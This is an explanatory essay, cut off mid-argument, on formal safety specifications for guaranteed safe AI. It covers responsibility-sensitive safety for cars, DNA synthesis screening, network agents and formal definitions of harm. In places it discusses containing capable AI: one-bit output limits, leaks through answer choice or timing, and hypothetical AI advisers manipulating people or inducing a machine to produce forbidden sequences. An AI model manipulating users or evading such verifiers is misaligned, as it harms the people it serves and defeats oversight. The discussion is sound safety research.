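# Does writing formal safety specifications for the real world require general intelligence?

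## What is a formal safety specification, and how is one written for a physical system?

A formal specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Engineers write them for aircraft controllers, robots that work near people and the software inside medical devices, because a computer can then check a design against the specification and sometimes prove that the design meets it. A safety specification rules out some kind of harm. "The two cars never touch" is the start of one, and it becomes formal when somebody has defined mathematically where each car begins and ends and what period "never" covers.

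Proof has a large advantage over testing because it covers every case the mathematics describes, including cases nobody would have thought to test. But it covers only those cases. If the description of a road leaves out ice, the proof doesn't show that the machine is safe on ice. So before anyone can prove a machine safe in the physical world, someone has to write down what counts as harm from that machine and how its actions could cause it.

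This matters for AI because some researchers want to use proofs to make powerful AI systems safe, and writing the specifications would be an enormous job. General intelligence is the ability to apply knowledge and reasoning to many domains, including unfamiliar ones. If the job requires it, an AI model able to write the specifications would be about as capable as the models it was meant to help restrain, so the verification tools could not be ready before those models. If the job can be split into narrower tasks, the tools could perhaps be ready first.

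### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of proposals its name. On their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and three components together produce that guarantee:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects that are acceptable;
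- a verifier, which is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

A verifier needs a world model to check whether a system's outputs will cause harm in the physical world. Without one, it can only check relations between the system's inputs and outputs, for instance that a login program never admits anyone who lacks the right password. Whether a steering command injures someone also depends on how the car responds, the condition of the road and what other drivers do next.

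Dalrymple and colleagues set requirements for the specification, the verifier and the world model. The specification should encode society's criteria for risk, which people would ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee has to be quantitative, but it may be weaker than a full proof, such as a bound on the probability of failure or an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification. They set no requirement for the AI itself, which can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that its output meets the specification.

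The guarantee always holds relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how to allow for a model that may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step and the specification covers n steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The proof in this example is already perfect, so only a more accurate model can raise the bound.

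### A worked example: how far behind the next car?

Keeping a safe distance on a motorway is one of the simplest real safety rules. Its best-known formal version comes from Mobileye, Intel's automated-driving division. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed it as part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

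The Mobileye researchers wanted proofs because showing safety through road testing would take too much driving. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. The researchers guessed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident in a billion hours. Demonstrating that on the road would take something like thirty billion miles, and any change to the car's planning software would mean starting over.

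Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out to prove that an automated car will never cause an accident. The stronger claim, that it will never be in one, can't be proved, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it. They based the weaker claim on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others, and reduced that duty to five common-sense rules. The first is not to hit anyone from behind.

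To formalise that one, take a single lane and two cars going the same way, neither of them reversing. The car in front may brake hard without warning. How large a gap must the rear car leave in order to be sure of stopping in time? The answer is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

with d set to zero wherever the sum comes out negative. The symbols mean the following:

- v_r and v_f are the present speeds of the rear car and the front car.
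- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the response time, the longest the rear car may take before it starts to brake.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the braking that the rear car commits itself to afterwards. It may brake harder than this, never more gently.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rule allows for in the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². In the first second, the rear car has not yet reacted and, at worst, is still accelerating, so it covers 31.5 m and reaches 33 m/s. It then travels another 136 m while braking at 4 m/s². The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops within 56 m. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 31.5 + 136 − 56, or about 111 m.

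The formula compares only the two places where the cars come to rest. This is enough because the rear car brakes more gently than the front car. If their speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so if it is positive at both moments, the cars never touch.

Under the complete rule, the rear car may drive freely within its limits while the gap is larger than d. Once the gap is d or less, the car has ρ seconds to react, after which it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue by induction that this rule prevents collisions. Any collision has to happen during a dangerous period, every dangerous period begins from a gap that was just large enough, and the required response keeps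 the car safe through each one.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a logician's introduction to the scheme, explains that the scheme is useful because it turns a claim about the future into a condition that a computer can check now. It also doesn't require a model of the other driver's mind. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes this as a way round the modelling problem, with each vehicle treated as a black box bound by a contract.

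The proof has also been checked by machine. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) modeled the two cars as a program that combines control decisions with differential equations for the motion, and used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover built for such systems, to prove that the cars never collide. Their proof relies on showing that, after every pass through the control loop, the point where the rear car could stop by braking at b_min is not beyond the point where the front car could stop by braking at b_max.

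### Where the judgement lies

A good physics student could check the algebra in an afternoon, but the numbers that go into it are harder to settle. Here is the formula with both cars at 30 m/s, under five sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | ρ (s) | a (m/s²) | b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear car brakes gently | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 111 m |
| Rear car brakes firmly | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 66 m |
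| Example values from the literature | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 70 m |
| Values fitted to a German rule of thumb | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 53 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 1 | 3 | 4 | no limit | 168 m |

Changing one parameter from 4 to 6 shortens the safe distance by 45 m, and the theorem is equally valid for both values. The third row uses values that Hasuo quotes as an example. The fourth comes from an analysis of German motorway traffic in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024). They chose b_min so that the formula would roughly reproduce the "halber Tacho" (half the speedometer), a rule of thumb German drivers learn for keeping a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 54 m at 108 km/h. This is a sensible way to choose the parameter, but it means that trusting the resulting distance depends on trusting the rule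 of thumb.

The parameter b_max is hard to set because the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value makes a real driver less likely to break the assumption but requires very defensive driving. With no limit, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, which is not how people drive in real traffic. They also note that drivers at 30 m/s commonly leave much less than 45 m.

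If b_max is set too low, the cars can collide even though the theorem still holds. For example, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule assumed a maximum of 8, it stops in 45 m. A rear car that left the prescribed 111 m and then behaved in the worst way the rule permits would hit it at about 34 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set these values, since they define what each road user may assume about the others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a philosophical treatment that restates RSS in a logic of obligation and permission, similarly argues that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

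The argument about the smallest gap also assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, a condition that Hasuo marks as crucial but that does not appear in the formula. For a car with excellent brakes behind a heavy lorry, b_min might really be 8 and b_max 4. The sum then comes out at about minus 13 m, so d becomes zero and any gap counts as safe. Yet in the first second the car can cover 31.5 m while the braking lorry covers 28 m, so a car that started 3 m behind would already have hit it. The published proof states the condition, but an engineer who copied only the formula into a program would lose it. This is a practical risk, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for automated cars on the ground that they brake better than human drivers.

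### The rule in temporal logic

The formula for d gives a distance, but a specification has to state what must happen over time. Temporal logic, the usual language for this, adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic is a version for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, and its basic statements are inequalities about those quantities. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". The new operators are G for "always" (globally), F for "eventually" (finally) and U for "until". An interval after an operator limits it to a stretch of time counted from the present. Reimann and colleagues give the example G{2 to 3}(v > 5), written here with the interval in braces. It is true now if v stays above 5 between two and three seconds from now.

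The obvious first attempt at the following rule is G(gap > d): at all times, the gap exceeds the safe distance. It is the wrong rule for one car to obey, because another driver can cut in and make it false through no fault of the car behind. RSS asks for a response, which one can write like this:

G( G{0 to ρ}(gap ≤ d) → F{ρ to ρ}(accel ≤ −b_min) )

Here accel is the rear car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, and the interval from ρ to ρ is a single instant. If the gap is unsafe throughout any period of ρ seconds, the rear car must be braking at b_min or harder at the end of it. Because the outer G applies this rule from every moment, the car must keep braking for as long as the gap stays unsafe. Another formula, G(gap ≤ d → accel ≤ a), limits how hard the car may accelerate before it has to brake.

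The long formula is wrong for a car that has braked to a stop too close to the one in front. The car's acceleration is zero, so it violates the rule by staying still, which is what it should do. Replacing the last bracket with (accel ≤ −b_min ∨ v_r = 0) fixes this. Strauss and Mitsch needed the same exception in their program, because without it time could not pass once a car had stopped.

Another research group's paper, *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020), expresses the highway rules in the same logic, using four subformulas that each have their own trigger or response. The subformulas constrain only the car under test. The other cars in the simulation behave as freely as possible, so assumptions about their worst behavior do not always make sense.

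Reimann and colleagues translated a harder source, ISO 34502, an international standard for the safety evaluation of automated driving. It describes 24 highway situations in which traffic creates a danger, such as a reckless cut-in, and they wrote a formula to detect each one in recorded traffic. In early trials, most of the formulas were true for certain recordings whatever the cars did, because of how "until" works. A statement of the form "the car keeps its lane until danger arises" is immediately true if danger is already present, so a recording that began with two cars too close together matched. To prevent this, they added a clause requiring a safe stretch at the start. An early definition of danger was also too loose and matched many recordings in which the other car hardly mattered.

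Then they ran the corrected formulas over drone recordings of German motorways, starting from 99,656 pairs of vehicles that came within the RSS distance of each other. A literal reading of the standard missed a significant share of the dangerous encounters, because the standard defines a car's "acceleration" as a difference in speed from the other car. Once they relaxed that definition and the one for relative position, the formulas detected over 96%. All the earlier versions were well-formed logic, so someone had to compare them with real traffic, and with what the standard's writers presumably intended, to find the errors.

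### Allowing for more than can happen

RSS assumes that the front driver may brake at any moment, at any strength up to b_max, rather than predicting what the driver will do. Real drivers rarely do most of what this allows. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. Anything proved collision-free in the model is therefore collision-free in reality, because the proof covers every real behaviour.

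Dalrymple and colleagues state the idea as a relation between a detailed and a coarse description of the same world. If the real dynamics run for one step from a detailed state, the coarse description of the result must be among the outcomes the coarse model allows from the coarse description of the starting state. They recommend this approach particularly for modelling people. A model that predicted people accurately would itself amount to a general intelligence, but a model can instead allow each person a set of possible behaviours and have the verifier check every one.

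A model that allows too many behaviours classifies harmless manoeuvres as unsafe, and the 168 m in the table shows how far that can go. Over-approximation also helps only if the modelled set contains every real behaviour. With b_max at 8, the RSS model over-approximates drivers who go forward in one lane and never brake harder than 8 m/s², but not everything that could happen on a road. Hasuo's example is a front car that is hit by a comet and stops dead. He deliberately excludes this case on the legal principle that nobody is liable for an act of God, so a judgement about liability sets one limit of the physical model.

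The car-following rule, which concerns two cars in a lane, also omits pedestrians, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add rules for them. On a residential street, the pedestrian has priority. Beside a fast road with a pavement, a car may assume that nobody on the pavement will suddenly run out. For someone standing in a residential street, with a half-second delay and 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, the formula gives a circle of radius 50 cm that cars must be able to stay out of. The car may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not step into its path. A court might accept that assumption as reasonable care, but parents on the street might want a different rule.

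Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues account for ice by allowing different braking parameters on wet, icy or snowy roads, but the car then has to know what surface it is on. If the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² on a frozen stretch while the front car, on dry tarmac, can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance rises from 111 m to about 248 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that driving conditions vary so widely that it is hard to keep the guarantee and still let the car drive usefully.

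The formula also doesn't account for sensor error, since it uses the measured gap and speeds as inputs. If the sensors read the front car's speed as 33 m/s when it is 30, the computed distance is about 12 m too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately in their paper, relying on redundant sensors and statistical validation instead of a proof. Hasuo lists perceptual error among the problems on which RSS needs more work.

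Engineers have ways to work with an incomplete model. Strauss and Mitsch derive monitors from their formal model that check, while the car is driving, whether the measured motion is one the model permits. As long as the check passes, the proof applies to the real car. A failed check means that the proof no longer applies, but it does not stop the car. Hasuo describes a system that can stop it. A complex controller drives, and whenever an RSS condition is about to fail, a switch hands control to a simple controller, which carries out the prescribed braking. In situations that no rule covers, the complex controller drives on a best-effort basis.

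### Five tasks

The example required five kinds of work, which overlap in practice. For instance, the stationary car came up during translation and exposed a gap in the rule.

1. Finding hazards means listing the ways in which harm could come about. The Mobileye researchers first tried the rule that whoever hits a car from behind is responsible, and then thought of a car that slows on a hill and rolls backward into the one below it. ISO 34502 makes the search more systematic by combining three families of trouble: faults in perception, the behaviour of traffic, and disturbances to the control of the vehicle. Its 24 highway scenarios come from the traffic family alone. Hasuo expects a comprehensive set of rules to take an enormous effort, because each driving situation needs a rule and a proof of its own.

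2. Modelling means deciding what to represent and how. Here two cars became points on a line with bounded acceleration, and a human driver became a range of braking strengths. A richer model would have had tyres and slopes in it, and a much harder proof.

3. Choosing acceptable risk covers the parameters and the target of one death in a billion hours. Measurement helps, since one can count how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s². No measurement settles how often is too often.

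4. Translation means turning a requirement that someone has already stated clearly in ordinary language into formal logic. "If you are too close for ρ seconds, be braking by the end of them" became the formula with the nested G. This is the most self-contained of the five, and the easiest to set as an exercise with a right answer.

5. Validation means checking that a specification or model says what its writers meant and fits reality, as distinct from proving that a system meets it. Reimann and colleagues were validating when they ran their formulas against recorded traffic.

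Proof helps least with validation. Hasuo gives two arguments about the rule for following distance. The first, that the rule prevents collisions, is a theorem. The second is that a car obeying the rule also respects the five common-sense principles. He declines to call this a theorem in the rigorous sense, because the principles are too informal to prove anything about. Small errors in validation can go unnoticed for years. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a clearance of roughly 15 m for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, using the same parameters as for one standing still, but the formula yields about 5 m with those parameters. A theorem prover would accept either distance. The researchers may have added a margin that they do not describe, or someone may have written metres for feet.

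All this work was needed for one lane and two cars, and for a kind of harm that is easy to recognise. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications for far more open-ended systems. One of their examples, a chatbot that never gives harmful advice, would first need a formal definition of harm. If AI models are to take over part of the writing, it matters which of the five tasks need general intelligence, and whether the model must have that intelligence or engineers and the public can keep supplying it.

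## Can safety be specified where people and living things are involved?

The rule for following another car is easier to specify because everybody agrees on what a collision is, and a single number, the hardest braking the rule allows for, covers whatever the driver in front might do. Advocates of proof hope to apply it far beyond roads. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, claim that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and that people can then set exact limits on what an AI may do.

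Three cases test that claim, each harder than the one before, and a different one of the five tasks fails first in each. In the first, a DNA synthesiser must not produce a dangerous pathogen. In the second, a software agent's ordinary network traffic must not break some system elsewhere whose weaknesses nobody knows. In the third, an AI must not manipulate the people it talks to.

### DNA synthesis

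A DNA synthesiser builds the sequence that a customer sends it. The obvious specification would be "never produce anything harmful to people". The main obstacle is modelling, because proving that an arbitrary new sequence is harmless would require a mathematical description of everything it might do inside a body. Finding the hazard is less of a problem, since biosecurity experts already worry about engineered viruses.

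In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson notes that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their guarantee covered bugs in the program, but not a safe landing or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect verification would have left the other four fifths. For AI, he expects at most guarantees about rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.

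He then argues that the worst threats are too complicated to model at all. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease can take years. Simulating one body for one year would take about 10^18 times as much computation, and more in practice because human cells are larger than the minimal one.

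A model also needs data about its starting state. Dickson's example is a Google project, published in 2024, that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes. He doesn't expect anyone to have such data for most AI threats in the near term.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimated that it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology before a synthesiser could verify that its DNA is safe for humans. He also objects to world models in general, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, which in his view only moves the difficulty. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats matter and why.

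Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main point is that a safety proof needs only a sound over-approximation, a model that allows for every outcome that could actually occur, rather than the predictive model Dickson asks for. Such a model doesn't need exact starting data either, because the proof can cover a range of starting states.

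How far this goes depends on how fast the range grows. If the uncertainty in some quantity doubled every hour (an invented rate), it would be about 17 million times wider after a day, and a bound that wide would exclude nothing. Careless arithmetic can also make bounds too wide. Suppose all we know about x is that it lies between 0 and 1, and we want bounds on x − x. A method that treats the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always zero. Verifiers have better methods, but these take more computation. Ammann accepts the restriction and thinks the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis and without chaotic dynamics.

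For DNA, she proposes replacing the simulation of what a sequence would do to a person's body over several years with a rule about one necessary step. A virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone, so the modeller asks whether anything the sequence codes for could bring about that entry, and rejects the sequence unless the answer is provably no. This question is still hard, but it concerns only a tiny patch of one cell's surface, so the modeller no longer needs to model Dickson's trillions of cells or map the patient's brain.

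I think this answers Dickson's points about complexity and starting data, at least as arguments that no guarantee is possible. But it proves something narrower than "harmless". A sequence might code for a poison, damage crops, or alter human cells after somebody deliberately puts it into them, another route Dickson mentions. Each of those needs its own rule, so finding hazards, which looked easy, becomes the open-ended task of listing every route to harm.

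The rule also has to be right about the step it covers. If the model of cell entry missed an unusual route into the cell, a sequence that passed could still infect people, much as a front car that brakes harder than b_max can still cause a collision. Only validation, through laboratory work and argument among biologists, can show whether the model has such a gap. Ammann herself says the scheme is too hard for present capabilities in various ways.

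### What a sound rule costs

Infection requires entering a cell, but the ability to enter cells doesn't make a sequence dangerous. Some gene therapies enter cells to deliver a treatment, and Ammann notes that her rule would block some of these therapies.

As a hypothetical example, suppose customers place 1,000,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous, and a sound rule blocks all 10 but also blocks 3% of the rest, or about 30,000 legitimate orders. The table varies the 3% and assumes that a reviewer spends an hour on each blocked order and works 2,000 hours a year.

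| Share of harmless orders flagged | Legitimate orders blocked | Blocked orders for each dangerous one | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100,000 | 10,001 | 50 working years |
| 3% | about 30,000 | 3,001 | 15 working years |
| 0.3% | about 3,000 | 301 | 18 months |
| 0.03% | about 300 | 31 | 8 weeks |

It may be worth spending fifteen working years on review to stop ten pathogens. But once reviewers can release a flagged order, the proof no longer covers the orders they release. Safety then depends on reviewers who see about 3,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one and will be under pressure to hurry. Without reviewers, the guarantee holds, but the 30,000 customers don't get their orders.

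A cautious rule would most affect customers who develop vaccines and gene therapies, because they work closest to the dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds challenged the defenders to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology lab that prevent unsafe outcomes without stopping the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on both genetic engineering and biosecurity.

Because the flag is too broad, Ammann's plan has further stages meant to reduce the number of orders refused. Scientists would develop an antibody against each flagged threat and refuse synthesis only where they couldn't find one, with monitoring to catch whatever gets through. But this would weaken the claim from "this cannot infect anyone" to "if this infects someone, doctors can treat it", which depends on hospitals as well as on biology.

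Omohundro favours a simpler rule. In a comment under Ammann's reply, he says he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic test for whether a sequence is safe. They assumed that a biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the formal problem was to build a machine that even a very capable AI couldn't induce to make anything else. That specification is easy to write, since a sequence is either on the list or not. No one has to model the human body, because the board's judgement replaces the model. The drawback is that nobody can make a new sequence until the board has considered it, and much research consists of making new sequences.

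### Ordinary traffic, unknown bugs

A commenter on Dickson's essay raised the case of the software agent. For example, a program might send a series of normal requests to a database server on the internet. If the server runs an old version of its software with an undiscovered bug, those requests could trigger it.

Proofs about a program's behaviour don't cover what its output does to other systems, so safety may be no easier to specify for computers than for viruses, even though a server's behaviour is exact and anyone with its code could in principle reproduce the failure. Programmers can already prove some properties of their own programs, for example that a robot never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The commenter expects full proofs of a program's behaviour to come within reach of present techniques.

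Finding hazards is the first step to fail here. The writer of the specification would have to describe every harmful series of requests for every system the agent might reach, including those that trigger bugs nobody has discovered. Having a server's code would help with that server if someone searched it for such bugs, but the agent's developers won't have the code of most servers on the internet.

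Ammann's approach doesn't work well here because it requires a step that dangerous actions have to take and most useful ones don't. The only step a network attack is certain to need is getting a message to its target, and all useful traffic takes that step too. The sound rule is therefore to disconnect the agent, which blocks 100% of harmless actions by the table's measure.

A gatekeeper could use a weaker rule that blocks less, such as letting the agent contact only approved servers, with requests in approved formats. This would stop many attacks, but an approved server can also have the bug, so the rule doesn't guarantee that traffic is harmless.

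Specifying how the receiving system must behave is more promising. "No input from the network makes this server run code that its owner didn't install" describes one program, and a proof of it covers messages that no one has thought of. Ammann points to seL4, a small operating-system core with a full formal proof, and to a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that used formal methods to remove exploitable bugs. She counts rebuilding software in this way among the most valuable uses of the approach. Omohundro likewise says he aims to make infrastructure safe against attack by AI.

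Until that rebuilding is finished, though, either the agent stays off every unverified system or the guarantee doesn't cover what it does there. The work also doesn't prevent harms that involve no bug. For example, an agent could order ten thousand taxis while every server behaves exactly as its owner specified.

### What counts as harm to a person?

Specifying a ban on manipulation fails at the first step, choosing what is acceptable. Even with a perfect model of how a listener would react to every possible sentence, someone would still have to decide which reactions count as manipulation and which as honest persuasion. Nobody has stated that requirement clearly in ordinary language, so it can't yet be translated into a formal specification. Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation, noting that a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context and that it isn't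 obvious whether a rule should forbid this.

Philosophers have had trouble with the wider notion of harm. One of them, Bradley, called it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offered a formal definition instead, partly because autonomous machines have no informal sense of harm to fall back on. (Halpern is also among the co-authors of Dalrymple and colleagues.)

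Their definition starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations saying how each depends on the others. One variable stands for the outcome. A utility function u scores each outcome for the person concerned, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a number d on the same scale is the default. An action harms the person if two conditions hold:

- The actual outcome is worse than the default: u(outcome) < d.
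- Some alternative action is such that taking the actual one instead caused this outcome instead of a better one.

To apply this to manipulation, suppose an AI adviser can send a man one of two messages about his savings, or send nothing. All the figures are invented. A frightening message would make him move the money to an account that leaves him at 0.6 on the scale. A plain comparison of accounts would lead him to a better one that leaves him at 0.8. With no message, he would leave the money where it is and end up at 0.4. The adviser sends the frightening message.

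The causal condition holds, because the frightening message left him at 0.6 and the plain one would have left him at 0.8. Whether he was harmed now depends only on the default, d. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, also measures the amount of harm, as the lower of the default and the utility of the better alternative, minus the utility of what actually happened.

| What the default represents | d | Harm? | Amount |
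|---|---|---|---|
| What he would have had with no adviser | 0.4 | no | 0 |
| What a typical customer ends up with | 0.7 | yes | 0.1 |
| What honest advice would have brought him | 0.8 | yes | 0.2 |

The man, the message and the money are the same in every row. A verifier enforcing "never harm a customer" with d set to 0.4 would allow the frightening message, and its proof would be correct. Choosing 0.8 means judging that people are entitled to honest advice. I agree with that judgment, but no theorem or measurement establishes it, and a society would have to settle it by deliberation or by law.

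Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that whether someone is harmed depends on the default chosen for comparison. Their example is a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters live partly on tips, it is natural to take the tip as the default, so the waiter is harmed. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, he isn't. They give no general recipe for choosing a default and say that reasonable people can disagree about it. They count this flexibility as an advantage because it shows where the disagreement lies. That is useful in a safety specification, because people can argue about a number in a published document but not about a default buried in a model's training.

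The verdict depends on which alternatives the modeller lists, as well as on the default. In another of their examples, a car drives into a safety fence to avoid a much worse crash, slightly injuring its passenger, Bob. On their definition, the car harmed Bob if the default is that he goes uninjured. They also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would have been no worse for him. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the manufacturer can say that the harm wasn't strict. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the modeller adds this third option and believes Bob, the harm is strict.

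Manipulation adds a difficulty that the waiter and fence examples don't have. The definition takes the person's utility function as given, but a skilful manipulator changes what the person wants. If the frightened man comes to value security above everything else, he may score his new account at 0.9. Someone has to decide whether to judge the outcome by his old preferences or his new ones.

Other formal definitions have the same problem. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what happened with the result of a default action. They argue that the definition by Beckers and colleagues is too permissive, because causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the others, while a second cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive with either. With "no treatment"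 as the default action, Richens and colleagues count no harm from the first treatment and harm to 10% of patients from the second. Beckers and colleagues count harm to 16% from the first and 20% from the second, because they also compare the treatments with each other. The second treatment is more harmful under both definitions, which matches how doctors choose. But a specification that capped harm at 15% of patients would allow both treatments under Richens and colleagues' definition and neither under that of Beckers and colleagues.

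Adding up harm across a population also requires choosing whether its distribution matters. Two policies might each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, with the first policy's victims chosen at random and the second's all from one poor minority. A specification that limits only total harm treats the policies as equal, though most people would not consider them equal.

### Modelling the listener

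Even if a society agreed on its defaults, the verifier would still need a model of the listener. Dalrymple and colleagues recommended allowing each person a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what they will do. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations are feasible without being so loose that they establish nothing useful. Another commenter, who broadly agreed with him, asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that an AI won't exploit that psychology.

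Physics limits the set of movements that a model of a car must include, since tyres grip only so well. No comparable limit applies to what people may do after reading a message. They may hand over a password, quit a job or stop taking their medicine. If the model allows all of these actions after any message, then every message is unsafe and the AI has to stay silent. If the model leaves some of them out, it is correct only if no message could lead a person to take those actions, and psychologists have no way to prove that.

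A third commenter pieced together an approach from Ammann's post that limits how much information the AI can convey. It assumes that a person is safe from manipulation by fewer than N bits of information, and restricts each use of the AI to one bit. To enforce the one-bit limit, Ammann describes requiring the AI to supply a solution along with a proof that it is correct and that it is the only solution. A capable system can then only choose between giving that answer and declining, so it cannot hide anything in its choice of answer.

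This works for a question with one right answer, like "what are the prime factors of this number?", but not for "write a letter to my sister". A reply of a hundred words, each chosen from a list of a thousand, can carry nearly 1,000 bits. Nobody knows a safe value for N either. The commenter adds that it would have to depend on time, because 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 in a year, and that an AI could leak extra information through how long it takes to answer. The person who posed the challenge wanted to know what fraction of economically valuable work could still be done if answers had to be provably unique. I have seen no estimate, but the fraction can't be large if letters, advice and teaching are all excluded.

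Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't seem promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety seems intractable. She adds that it is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out.

Differences in people's behaviour sometimes average out, so people aren't a barrier everywhere. If a million households each draw 1 kilowatt on average, typically vary by 1 kilowatt either way, and vary independently, their total typically varies by only about 0.1%. An engineer can bound that total without knowing anything about any one household. A heatwave breaks the independence, so the model needs a separate allowance for it. Ammann's proposed uses include electricity grids and supply chains, which seem to me much better candidates than conversation.

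Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach can work, and about the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters, though he grants that these are often different advocates. Ammann's position is consistent on this point. She thinks the systems she has in mind may be too dangerous to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology, so she plans to use them only for outputs that a verifier can check. But this plan avoids manipulation by restricting how the AI is used, and no one has written a specification that would rule out manipulation in conversation.

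### The bet on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds has bet money on his doubts. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a list of projects, including a mechanical lock with a formal proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock project a beautifully compact crux and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail. One of Dalrymple's co-authors accepted, staking $1,000 against his $10,000.

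Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if no formally verified design exists, if the proof doesn't cover picking, or if there are fewer than three consistent copies of the lock. The design must allow at least a thousand distinct keys, and the people trying to pick the lock can study it in advance. If such locks exist, he loses at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick them and failed, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. If an expert succeeds, he wins. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

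At these odds, Hatfield-Dodds needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even and his opponent needs only about 9%, so his opponent didn't need much confidence to accept the bet. A lock also looks like an easy case compared with the others. It has a few moving parts and involves no biology or conversation, and the people involved are the ones trying to open it.

Even so, the two sides couldn't say in advance exactly what "pick" means. One participant asked about a custom-built device that opens the lock without damage but in a way no locksmith would recognise. He thought it would probably count, but that a robot arm taking the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket would not. Another replied that any definition would have holes nobody anticipated, and that finding a good one was a large part of the project. The two sides left the question to an arbiter from the team that runs the forum LessWrong.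 The bet can't be settled before the end of 2026.

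## Why might writing specifications take general intelligence?

To settle what counts as picking a lock, the people who made the bet had to think about robot arms and keys in pockets, which have little to do with how a lock works. Someone specifying safety for an electricity grid would have many more of these outside matters to think of. That suggests an argument that AI models won't be able to write the specifications until they are broadly capable:

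1. A guarantee is only as good as its specification and world model.
2. Finding hazards and modelling draw on wide knowledge, some of which nobody has written down.
3. Specialised models, which developers train for one kind of task, lack that breadth.
4. Human experts are too few to do the work at the scale needed.
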